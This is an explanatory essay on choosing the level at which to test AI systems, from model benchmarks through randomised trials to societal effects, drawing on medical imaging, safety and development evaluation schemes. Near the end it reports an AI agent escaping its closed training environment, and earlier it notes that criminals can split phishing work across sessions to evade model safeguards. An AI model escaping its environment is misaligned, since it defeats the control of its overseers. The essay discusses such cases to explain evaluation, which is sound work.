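# Choosing the level at which to test AI systems, from a single tool to society

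## What a level of testing is

Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) range from marking a model's answers to a fixed list of questions to tracking what happens to patients, workers or markets once people start using a product. The tests differ in method, cost and level, which is how much of the world around the AI model they cover. A test can cover the model alone, the finished product, the product and its users, the later results in those users' lives, or a whole society in which the product has become common.

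Levels matter because people often read a result at one level as though it held at another. For example, when a model passes a medical licensing exam, a newspaper might conclude that patients who consult it will get better care. That may be true, but the exam cannot establish it, because nobody observed what patients would type, believe or do next.

Suppose a company sells a tool for writing job applications. The user pastes in a CV and a job advertisement, and the tool drafts a letter that the user can edit and send. Testers would ask a different question about this tool at each level.

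| Level | What the test takes in | A question about the application tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network alone | Given a CV and a vacancy, does it write a good letter? |
| System | The model with its instructions, tools, filters, data sources and interface | Are the letters that come out of the finished product good? |
| User | The system and the person working with it | Do people use it well? |
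| Outcome | What later happens to users, or to an institution that adopts the tool | Do users get more interviews? |
| Society | Everyone whom wide use affects, including people who never touch the tool | Does the labour market match people to jobs better? |

Published schemes divide the levels differently and use other names for them. The distinction between model and system matters because two companies can build on the same model and sell products that write very different cover letters. One product might pass the whole CV to the model, while the other passes only the first page and the model invents experience to fill the gap.

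Tests of the model or the system measure tool effectiveness, which is how well the tool does its intended task, judged by its own output. A user study scores what people do or decide with the tool. An impact evaluation estimates how an outcome, such as income or health, differs from what it would have been without the AI.

The society level includes the effects people have on one another, so it is more than the outcome level with a larger sample. A *spillover* is an effect of one person's use of AI on people who do not use it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social and computer scientists, describes how such effects spread. A person takes information from one AI and shares it through another, on a platform where other AIs gather their data. Designers usually have goals for their own part of that chain and ignore what passes between it and the rest.

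### Benchmarks, trials and the counterfactual

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For the application tool, it might consist of 500 pairs of CVs and vacancies, with recruiters marking each letter out of ten. The recruiters only score the letters, and nobody in the test uses the tool to look for a job, so this is not a user study. Benchmarks are good for comparing tools under identical conditions. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current evaluation consists of such comparisons between AI systems, and that multiple-choice benchmarks in particular often leave out how the system interacts with its users and surroundings.

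To find out what difference the tool makes to people, a researcher needs to compare what happened to them with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the tool. If Y(1) is the number of interviews a jobseeker gets with the tool and Y(0) is the number the same jobseeker gets without it, the tool's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers, because the person either had the tool during that period or did not.

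The obvious substitutes for the missing number are misleading. Comparing people who chose the tool with people who did not mixes the tool's effect with other differences between the groups, since those who chose it may be keener or more desperate. Comparing the same people before and after they got the tool also counts the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as the start of the hiring season.

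A randomised trial deals with both problems by assigning access at random. If researchers give access to 500 of 1,000 jobseekers this way and use the other 500 as a control group, the two groups will on average be alike in experience, motivation and local economic conditions. The difference between their average numbers of interviews therefore estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). The individual effects stay unknown, so an average gain of half an interview per person could mean that everyone gained a little or that a few people gained a lot.

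That reasoning assumes that each person's result depends only on that person's own access to the tool. If jobseekers with the tool get interviews that would otherwise have gone to jobseekers without it, the control group no longer shows how jobseekers would have done without the tool.

Evaluators also need to state what the control group gets. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises them to describe the comparison group clearly and, if the comparison is "business as usual", to document it before the AI is introduced. Paskov and colleagues point out that AI tools are now part of so many everyday workflows that researchers struggle to specify a control condition and keep it free of AI. If half the control group already drafts its letters with a general chatbot, the trial compares the new tool with a mixture of chatbots and unaided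 writing. That comparison suits a job centre deciding whether to buy the tool, but not an economist who wants to know how AI as a whole affects job search.

A randomised trial is a method that researchers can use at several levels. If they score the application letters that the two groups send, they have run a user study. If they wait and count the interviews each group gets, they have run an impact evaluation. With enough money and time, they could assign whole towns at random and measure how quickly vacancies fill.

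### What researchers count and what they assign

Besides the level, researchers choose a unit of analysis and a unit of randomisation for every trial, and readers easily confuse the three. The unit of analysis is what the study counts and draws conclusions about, such as an answer, a person, a firm or a labour market. The unit of randomisation is what researchers assign by chance to use the AI or not.

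Suppose the company recruits 40 job centres, randomly picks 20 to offer the tool, and records how many interviews each jobseeker gets. This test is at the outcome level, its unit of analysis is the jobseeker, and its unit of randomisation is the job centre. The company could have randomised jobseekers instead without changing the level or the unit of analysis.

Whether to assign individuals or whole centres depends on how people influence each other. Jobseekers at the same centre talk, and an adviser who has seen a hundred of the tool's letters may start giving the same tips to people in the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the pattern of influence. Assigning whole centres keeps most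 conversations between people in the same group. But assigning individuals lets the researcher detect an effect of a given size with fewer people, as the UK *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* mentions.

The size of that advantage is a matter of arithmetic. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, work through a trial that assigned 21 school classrooms containing 625 children. Children in one classroom resemble each other more than children picked at random, so each extra child from the same room adds less than one child's worth of information. To correct for this, the researcher divides the sample by a quantity called the design effect:

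design effect = 1 + (M − 1) × ICC

M is the average group size, here 29.8, and ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike the members of a group are, here 0.02. The design effect is therefore 1.576, which means the 625 children provide about as much information as 397 independently sampled children. Even a slight resemblance within classrooms reduces the effective sample size by more than a third. Ignoring this resemblance is a unit-of-analysis error, which makes the margins of error too narrow and chance differences easier to mistake for effects.

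The same mistake is easy to make in a user study. If 50 people write ten letters each, the study has 500 letters but not 500 independent pieces of evidence, because a careless writer will tend to write ten careless letters. In *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, Lengnick-Hall, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the corresponding rule for analysis: the assignment should enter the statistical model at the level where the randomisation took place.

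Some studies have no unit of randomisation. In a hypothetical case in the UK *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, 300 general practices pilot an AI tool that prioritises support for patients with a chronic lung disease, and the evaluators count flare-ups and hospital stays among roughly 13,000 patients. The practices receive the tool and the patients supply the data, but the practices volunteered rather than being randomly assigned. Practices with sicker patients may have been quicker to sign up. The evaluators therefore compare changes over time in these patients with changes in similar patients at similar practices outside the pilot. This is a quasi-experiment, and it also assumes that without the tool both groups would have changed at about the same rate.

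### Two errors of inference

Social scientists and epidemiologists faced the problem of levels long before AI, and they have names for two common errors. The atomistic fallacy is drawing conclusions about groups from data on individuals. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups.

Suppose two translation firms employ 100 people each. In firm A, 20 translators use an AI tool and average 2 errors per document, while the other 80 average 4. In firm B, 80 use the tool and average 6 errors, while the other 20 average 8. Within each firm, users make two fewer errors per document than non-users. But firm B, which has more users, averages 6.4 errors per document overall, compared with 3.6 at firm A. Firm B translates legal contracts, which are harder, so its staff make more errors and more of them took up the tool. Inferring from the differences within each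 firm that firms with more users make fewer errors would be an example of the atomistic fallacy.

Randomising translators within each firm would not remove this problem. A trial could show that the tool saves every user two errors, and firm B would still have the worse record. In this example the individual gains add up, so if everyone at firm B used the tool, the average there would fall to 6. The gains may not add up where people compete or otherwise affect each other, as applicants for one vacancy do.

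An office of 100 people illustrates the ecological fallacy. Sixty of them use an AI assistant, and thirty of the 100 made a serious mistake last month. These totals don't show whether users make more mistakes than non-users. If none of the thirty were users, the error rate is zero among users and 75% among everyone else. If all thirty were users, it is 50% among users and zero among everyone else. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains that the sociologist W. S. Robinson used a table of the same kind in 1950 to show that many different patterns inside a group produce the same totals.

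Robinson also gave a real example, which *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts. US states with a higher share of foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, even though foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate than native-born ones. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. A similar mistake with AI would be to see that regions with heavy chatbot use have low unemployment and conclude that using a chatbot helps a person find work.

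*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a habit among epidemiologists of treating findings about individuals as inherently truer than findings about groups. This habit is a side effect of Robinson's warning, and it is a prejudice. A question about a labour market needs data on the labour market, even when researchers have measured its individual members well.

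Strictly, the two fallacies concern individuals and groups, so they cover the steps between users, institutions and societies. They don't cover the step from a model to its users, because a model's benchmark score describes only the model, not a person using it.

Careful wording prevents some of these slips. Lengnick-Hall and colleagues ask researchers to name the level of each thing in a finding, so that readers know, for example, whether "readiness" describes a clinic or a nurse. "The tool improves job applications" fails that standard, since it could refer to drafts, sent letters or success in getting hired. The template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter, with slots for the people, the kind of access, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period. For the invented trial, any claim broader than the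 completed template would need more evidence. The template would read: among jobseekers at these 40 centres, the offer of the tool changed the number of interviews per person by X, with a margin of error of Y, compared with the centres' usual help, over three months.

### Level and realism

A test's level is separate from its realism, which is how closely its tasks, people and conditions resemble those of actual use. A test at any level can be more or less realistic, so "real-world testing" is not the highest level, though people often speak of it as if it were.

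Students in a laboratory who use the tool to write letters for made-up vacancies are taking part in a user study, though an unrealistic one, because they have no job at stake. The company can also pull 10,000 drafts from its live service, written for real people and real vacancies, and have recruiters mark them. This material is realistic, but the test is still a test of the system, because the company scores only what the tool produced and never learns what the users did with it. The consultancy Nous Group's *What we talk about when we talk about AI evaluation* makes the same point about GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from real occupations. GDPval uses tasks that people do at work, but it does not test what happens when people use the output in their organisations.

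When a study changes both the level and the realism of a test, it is hard to tell which change affected the result. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* gives an older example from the development of PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is near them. The company combined a leading model for locating people in an image with a face-recognition model that had scored above 90% in earlier tests. On a realistic set of images, the combined system recognised 10% of the people.

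Microsoft concludes that a system of several models is more than the sum of its parts, and that may well be right. But the images had changed too. In the realistic set, people were not always facing the camera, and a face-recognition model might do badly on such images even on its own. To learn how much of the drop in performance came from joining the models and how much from the harder images, the developers would have to run the face-recognition model by itself on the realistic set, changing only the level of testing and keeping the realism fixed.

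## Published schemes of levels, and whether they form a ladder

The five levels in the job-application example are one way to divide the range from model to society. Researchers who study medical scans, AI safety and development aid divide it differently. They also disagree about order, particularly about whether a tool has to succeed at one level before it is worth testing at the next. If it does, finding that a tool fails a cheap test can save the cost of a trial. If it doesn't, evaluators who stop after a bad result may reject a useful tool, and those who wait for good results before moving up may discover a harm late.

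### Six levels for medical imaging

Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, proposed six levels for judging what a scan contributes to a patient's care, from the quality of the image to the costs and benefits for society. A good result at one level may not lead to a benefit at the next. A clear image does not help the patient if the person reading it misses the tumour. A correct reading may change nothing if the doctor who ordered the scan had already reached the same diagnosis, and even a new diagnosis may not help if no treatment exists.

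In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) adapted the levels to AI so they could sort the published evidence on 100 radiology products on sale in Europe. They split the lowest level in two and listed typical measures for each level.

| Level | What a study at this level shows | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1t. Technical efficacy | Whether the software works technically | Reproducibility, error rate, agreement with other software |
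| 1c. Potential clinical efficacy | Whether a clinic could use it | Correlation with other methods, potential predictive value |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How well the software performs by itself | Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it detects), specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | What it adds to the diagnosis | Radiologists' performance with and without the AI |
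| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | How it affects decisions about care | Changes in treatment or follow-up examinations |
| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients do better | Quality of life, illness, survival |
| 6. Societal efficacy | How costs compare with benefits | Cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by the person's health) |

The adaptation changed what levels 2 and 3 test, so the same level number means different things for a scanner and an AI product. In the 1991 scheme, level 2 tested the scanner and its reader together, because a person had to interpret the images. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' version, level 2 tests the software alone, and the radiologist comes in at level 3. The original level 3 concerned the referring physician, who orders the scan and acts on the report.

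Level 6 is also narrower than the word "societal" suggests. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes its measures as similar to those for individual patients, but at the scale of a population. Adding up costs and health gains this way can easily leave out the effects people have on each other. It might not capture, for example, young doctors avoiding radiology because they expect AI to take the work.

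### Three layers for generative AI

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Fryback and Thornbury had looked for the benefit of a scan, whereas this group looked for the harms of systems that generate text, images, audio or video.

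Tests at the capability layer examine the AI system and its technical parts. Typical measures are how often it makes factual errors, how far it reproduces stereotypes and how much worse it performs in some languages than in others. They also cover the training data and the energy the system uses. Evaluators may run a fixed test or have people try to provoke bad behaviour.

Tests of human interaction examine what happens to the people who use the system or see its output. Researchers check whether the system works for these people, whether it works better for some groups than for others, and whether people come to rely on it too much. They run psychology experiments, observe workplaces such as hospitals, or follow users over time.

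Systemic impact covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, such as changes in the labour market, trust in public media or the local water supply used to cool a data centre. Studies at this layer can also be small, since Weidinger and colleagues include an AI system's effect on how one clinic provides care.

They use misinformation to show how the layers differ. A capability test can measure how often a system states falsehoods. The human interaction layer covers whether people believe those falsehoods, which depends on who is reading and on whether the product labels its output clearly. The systemic impact layer covers whether the public loses trust in shared sources of news, which depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

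### Four levels for development projects

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) deals with products such as maths tutors, health assistants and advice services for farmers in low- and middle-income countries. Technical teams and economists had been using the word "evaluation" for different activities, and the playbook puts both kinds in one scheme of four levels, each with its own question:

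- **Model:** Does the AI system perform as intended? Evaluators score its answers against a "golden dataset" of realistic questions with ideal answers.
- **Product:** Does the product engage and retain users? The basic measures are how many people use it once and how many use it repeatedly.
- **User:** Does it change users' thoughts, feelings and behaviour in ways that should lead to the intended outcome? Researchers combine usage logs with surveys and interviews.
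- **Impact:** Does it improve outcomes such as learning, illness or income, compared with a counterfactual?

The model level covers the whole system, despite its name. In a draft of the playbook, its co-publisher The Agency Fund (2025) gives the example of an AI agronomist for farmers in Senegal who write in Pulaar. The system checks a farmer's question for malicious intent, translates it into English, looks up information about crops and the farmer, writes an answer, checks it and translates it back into Pulaar.

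FarmerChat, an advice service that reaches about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, illustrates the four levels. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports that on one crop-advice benchmark, extra training raised average recall, the share of correct responses the system retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5. At the product level, dropping a long registration form improved sign-up completion by 21%. At the user level, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had taken practical action on their farm because of the advice. These figures don't measure how much more farmers earn from their harvests, but randomised trials of the effect on farmers' outcomes are under way.

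### Where the schemes disagree

The table sets the schemes beside the levels from model to society, with one extra row for whether anyone uses the product.

| What the test covers | Medical imaging (1991, adapted 2021) | Generative AI safety (2023) | Playbook (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | No separate level | Capability | No separate level |
| System | 1t, 1c and 2 | Capability | Model |
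| Whether people use it | No separate level | Part of human interaction, with wider adoption under systemic impact | Product |
| What users think, decide or do | 3 and 4 | Human interaction | User |
| Outcomes | 5 | Human interaction for the user, systemic impact for an institution | Impact |
| Society | 6, as costs and benefits | Systemic impact | No level |

The schemes number their levels differently, so a hospital could announce success at level 2 after showing that its software finds tumours, and a charity could announce the same after showing that people keep opening its app.

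The playbook's separate level for engagement makes sense for a voluntary app, because a farmer with little mobile data has to decide whether each question is worth asking, while a radiologist may see AI output as part of the job. In the imaging scheme, a product that radiologists ignored would produce no change at level 3, and the study might not show whether they had ignored it or consulted it without benefit.

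The schemes differ most at the top. Only Fryback and Thornbury's ends by weighing costs and benefits to society. The systemic layer of Weidinger and colleagues is wider but does not require totaling the gains and losses. The playbook's highest level compares people who have the product with people who do not. It advises keeping spillovers from spoiling that comparison, for instance by assigning whole villages to one group or the other. This is sensible for measuring the product's effect on users. But if farmers with the app all plant the same profitable crop and its price falls, farmers without the app lose income too, and the playbook has no level for measuring that loss.

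### The argument for a ladder

According to Fryback and Thornbury, success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success at the higher ones. A tool that fails at level 2 must therefore also fail at level 3, so a level 3 study is unnecessary.

Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, apply this reasoning to AI. They call each level foundational for the next, so if a tool fails technically, testing it at later levels becomes "redundant". In their example, a tool for stroke care has to process brain scans reliably before it can find blocked arteries. Finding them may speed up diagnosis, which may lead to more operations to remove clots, and those operations may reduce long-term brain damage.

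The argument's two premises are that the benefit reaches the patient by a single route and that each step on that route depends on the one before. Both are plausible for the stroke tool.

They fit less well with local efficacy, the seventh level that Boverhof and colleagues add at the top. Local efficacy is whether the earlier results hold in a particular hospital, with its own patients, workflow, computers and budget. A hospital can estimate the effect on its budget, have local staff score the tool on several criteria, and monitor it in use. Monitoring can begin in "shadow mode", in which the AI runs without influencing any decision.

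This is useful advice, but local efficacy fits poorly as the top level. The scope widens with each level up to level 6, which covers society, whereas level 7 returns to one hospital. That hospital can also check its own results at any lower level, such as the tool's accuracy on local scans. Local efficacy is therefore closer to a requirement that tests be realistic than to a further level of testing. It also doesn't depend on success at level 6. A tool could suit a hospital's budget and still cost society more than it is worth if patients' families bear some of the costs.

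*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, presents an early version of the playbook's scheme and gives a more modest reason for working upwards. They argue that unreliable AI will struggle to improve people's lives, and that a lack of engagement "often predicts" a lack of impact. This is a claim about likelihood, so a few exceptions do not refute it. It supports doing the cheap tests first, but not treating their results as final.

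### The argument against a ladder

Weidinger and colleagues write that their layers are "not sequential or dependent on each other", and that evaluators can work on all of them at once. Their reasoning comes from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials in a tightly controlled process, engineers could examine how each part might fail and treat those checks together as an assessment of the whole. That method fails when people and software interact freely, because the interaction can cause harm even if every part works as designed. Whether a capability causes harm therefore depends on its context, so a test of capability alone cannot establish safety.

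Fryback and Thornbury could accept all of this, since they also deny that success at a low level is sufficient. Showing that the layers have no fixed order takes a further argument, and Weidinger and colleagues supply part of it. In their account, higher layers also affect lower ones. Human annotators label the examples that developers use to adjust a system, so the annotators' opinions and backgrounds help to shape its capabilities. A team that waits to finish with capability before looking at society may find that society has changed the capability. They add that some harms are too small to detect in individual users but become noticeable across a whole society, so a reassuring user study is no reason to skip the study of society.

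The independence they claim is limited, though. They treat capability results as early signs of harm at later layers, so a result at one layer is still evidence about another. Nobody can observe a product's wide use before its release, so evaluators who start on systemic impact at that stage can use only forecasts or evidence from comparable technologies.

Medical testing has similar disagreements. In *From biomarkers to medical tests*, a European group of laboratory specialists contrasts its account with earlier "linearly staged models". Hayeems, Dimmock and colleagues (2020) take a middle position in *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*. They applied Fryback and Thornbury's levels to tests that read a patient's whole genome, and hold that levels 1 to 3 depend on one another, while effects on treatment, patients and society can arise independently. For example, a diagnosis might leave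 the patient's treatment unchanged but alert relatives to their own risk, an effect the paper counts at level 6.

### Benefits that skip a level

A tool that fails at a low level but succeeds at a higher one would refute the strict ladder. A good candidate is an inaccurate tool that makes its user take a second look.

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 chest X-rays and finds 40 of the 50 that show a nodule. An AI tool working alone finds 30 of the 50 and also flags 95 healthy scans. A hospital that required AI to find at least as many nodules as its staff would reject this tool. But suppose 6 of the tool's 30 are among the 10 the radiologist missed. The radiologist's total rises from 40 to 45 if they look again at every flagged scan, recognise 5 of those 6, and never drop a correct finding because the tool failed to flag it.

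A defender of the ladder can correctly reply that the tool has some accuracy, and that most of the benefit depends on it. The tool flags 125 scans in all. A random selection of 125 scans would include on average 1.25 of the 10 missed nodules, and the radiologist would recognise about one on a second look. So roughly one of the five extra nodules comes from the second look alone, and roughly four come from the tool's choice of scans.

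Setting the pass mark is difficult because a more accurate tool can be less useful. Suppose a second tool finds 40 of the 50 nodules, but exactly the same 40 as the radiologist. It is more accurate than the first tool but finds nothing the radiologist misses. A hospital that tested accuracy first and kept the more accurate tool would discard the one that helps. To set the pass mark at level 2, the hospital has to know what its radiologists overlook, which it can learn only by studying the radiologists.

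Accuracy is closer to a strict requirement when users can't check the output themselves. A radiologist can look at the X-ray again to see whether a flag is right, but a doctor can't check a genome sequence by looking at the patient, so a laboratory error is likely to become an error in the doctor's thinking. This may explain why Hayeems and colleagues keep the ladder for their first three levels.

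Tools that only save money are another awkward case, which Boverhof and colleagues discuss. For AI that handles routine administration, they expect cost savings at level 6 to matter most. They also describe cost-minimisation analysis, for tools that are cheaper but probably do not improve patients' health. Such a tool succeeds at level 6 with no gain at level 5. They answer that less paperwork could give radiologists more time for careful diagnosis, and they still recommend going through every level, though faster. The extra time may well help, but the savings do not depend on it. The ladder can accommodate these tools if success at levels 3 to 5 means only that the tool does no damage there. Those levels then become safety checks, and the benefit no longer depends on gains at them.

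### An accurate tool that nobody uses

A tool that gives excellent answers but has no users is a standard example in warnings against relying on benchmarks. The Center for Global Development calls perfect responses worthless if the product fails to engage people. The example is still consistent with a ladder, in which success at one level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the next.

Lack of use also affects how to read a disappointing trial. If non-users gain nothing, then

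average effect of access = share of people who use the tool × average effect on users

Suppose a charity gives 1,000 farmers access to an advice app, 200 of them use it, and those 200 earn $50 more on average as a result. The average effect of access is 0.2 × $50, or $10 per farmer. If the charity runs a trial that can't distinguish $10 from zero, it might conclude that the app doesn't work, although it works well for the farmers who use it. Unless the charity also measures use, it can't tell whether the advice was bad or too few farmers read it. This is a good reason to test at several levels, even if the levels have no strict order.

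Another problem with treating engagement as a rung is that more of it is not always better. FarmerChat users who opened its visual stories had longer sessions, but the Center for Global Development notes that this could reflect confusion. A farmer who gets the right answer on the first try and closes the app will look less engaged than one who has to ask five times. Some people may also benefit without using the product, by copying a neighbour who does.

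### Harm from tools that work

A medical scan can work correctly and still lead to harm. Scans often reveal something unrelated to the reason for ordering them. Some of these incidental findings are real abnormalities that would never have troubled the patient. Doctors call a correct diagnosis overdiagnosis when it brings little or no benefit. A scan that is accurate, changes the doctor's view and leads to treatment does well at levels 1 to 4, but the patient may still be worse off if the treatment was an unnecessary operation.

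Waite and colleagues cite a survey of 376 US internists in which 86.7% reported that incidental findings had harmed patients of theirs, more often psychologically than physically. The survey doesn't measure what share of patients are harmed. Even so, an AI tool that finds more of these harmless abnormalities could score higher at level 2 and lower at level 5, which is a problem for anyone who uses accuracy to choose between products.

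Weidinger and colleagues mention a different risk of wide use, that knowledge and creative work become more uniform when many people depend on similar systems. If a writing assistant suggests much the same plot to a million authors, each may write a better story, but readers may find the books duller as a whole. Scoring the stories one at a time would not reveal this problem.

This is consistent with the claim that low-level success is necessary for benefit, but it shows that the claim does not extend to harm. A benefit that depends on a chain of steps is lost if any step fails, whereas harm can occur even when every step succeeds, and a failed step can itself cause harm.

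Higher-level tests are redundant after a low-level failure only if the failure keeps the tool out of use. Boverhof and colleagues place their first two levels before clinical use, when a hospital can still decline to install the tool. If the hospital discovers that the tool is inaccurate after a year of use, it has good reason to study patient outcomes, because it needs to know which patients the errors harmed.

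## Testing the tool alone

Tests of tool effectiveness leave out users, institutions and society. This gives the tests most of their practical advantages, though critics see it as a weakness.

### The case for starting with the tool

Suppose the company behind the job-application tool rewrites the instructions it gives the model and wants to know whether the letters have improved. It can run its 500 pairs of CVs and vacancies through the old and new versions, and recruiters can mark both sets of letters without knowing which is which. This might take a few days, whereas a trial with jobseekers would take months, and by the end the company might have switched to another model.

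The comparison also avoids the problem of the missing counterfactual, because the company can compare the letters that both versions write for the same CV. The letters vary a little from run to run, but the company can run each case several times and average the marks. Because both versions are tested on the same easy and hard vacancies, even a small improvement is fairly easy to detect.

Other companies can run the same 500 cases, so buyers can compare products. Companies can do all of this before release, when a bad letter won't lose anyone a job.

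Testing the tool alone can also help the developer find faults to fix. If a letter invents work experience, the developer can check whether the whole CV reached the model. But if a trial finds that users get no more interviews than the control group, the cause could be the letters, the users' edits or employers' dislike of AI writing. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends testing a product's components separately when the whole underperforms. If an assistant leaks private data, such tests can show whether it does so when using a tool or when writing its answer.

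### Whether the tool works at all

A tool that does not work cannot deliver the benefit its seller promises. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and policymakers often debate whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse while taking for granted that it works. For example, audits of hiring tools mostly check whether the tool selects people from different groups at similar rates, a test that a tool that picked applicants at random would pass on average. They rarely check whether the tool can identify good applicants.

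Raji and colleagues argue that weighing a product's drawbacks against its benefits makes sense only if the product works, and that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. They add that failure to work is often easier to measure than other harms, and harder for a seller to dispute.

From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, the researchers took 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face-recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. These cases show that some organisations deploy tools that a simple test would have ruled out, but they can't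 be used to estimate what share of AI products fail, because the researchers selected cases of failure.

But a simple test would miss some of the failures that Raji and colleagues describe. Some come from attempting impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. If a benchmark for that task pairs police mugshots with ordinary portraits, a model could score well by recognising mugshots. Others occur after deployment, including unexpected interactions with users or other software. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces their classification, warns that some faults may appear only in realistic use. Raji and colleagues make a good case for asking first whether a tool works, but testing the tool alone may not answer that question.

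The argument also applies best to tools that are useless or nearly so. The chest X-ray tool was poor by itself, finding fewer nodules than the radiologist, but it was still useful because it found some that the radiologist had missed.

### Safety as a property of the whole

The opposing argument, which Weidinger and colleagues draw on, comes from system safety, a branch of engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that a system can fail even when each part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew the legs could produce this signal, and the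 software responded to it as designed.

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Parts that each work as designed can cause harm when they interact.
2. Whether an output does harm depends on its context.
3. A test of one part leaves out most of the interactions and the context.

It concludes that no test of a part can certify that the whole is safe.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car together with the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. By contrast, researchers studying the safety of the most advanced AI models typically ask questions that are not tied to one use, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

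In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the premise about context in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may say only that a deadline is near and the recipient should click. The page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the criminal doesn't have to show that page to the model. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, here in email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

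They make the same point about disinformation. A model that never states a falsehood could still help a propagandist by accurately summarising news stories, to which the propagandist would add misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. At first they also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject has consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Users lose much less from this than they would if developers blocked all emails, so the case for a defence inside the model depends partly on how much legitimate use it would prevent.

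*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. This is a fair objection to the original essay's title, but a weaker one to the essay itself, which allows exceptions and says that aligning models is not useless. The reply is also about where to put safety measures, whereas the system-safety argument is about what a test can show. A developer can make a model less dangerous and still be unable to certify from the model alone that its use will be safe.

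A commenter on the original essay thought it odd for companies to say that their models are as intelligent as people but can't work out what a user intends. But intelligence doesn't replace missing information. A human copywriter who received the same request for an email about a deadline couldn't identify the fraud either.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, weaken the premise somewhat. An agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email and sends it has access to the whole scheme. But a careful criminal could still divide the work between separate sessions, so models may become better at stopping careless misuse than careful misuse.

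### Dangerous capabilities

For some harms, a test of one part can certify the whole. If an attack requires a model to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, and the model cannot do so under any conditions, then the attack will not happen through that model, regardless of the bank's staff, its other software or the attacker's motives.

Evaluators learn less from a positive result, meaning a finding that the model has a dangerous capability. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen may never contribute to an attack, because the attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to work in it. Both premises about interaction and context hold here. A positive result is therefore only a reason to look at the context, whereas a well-founded finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can be informative in every context.

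Raji and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2022 when they called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature, since a system has to work before it can work too well. The logic is sound, but AI has since become much more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its closed training environment.

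Many AI companies already base safety policies on tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

These policies depend on showing that a model lacks a capability, and that is hard to show. Suppose evaluators have a model try to break into a test server 300 times, and it fails every time. If it had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But if the rate were 0.1%, all 300 attempts would still fail about 74% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting in at least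 once.

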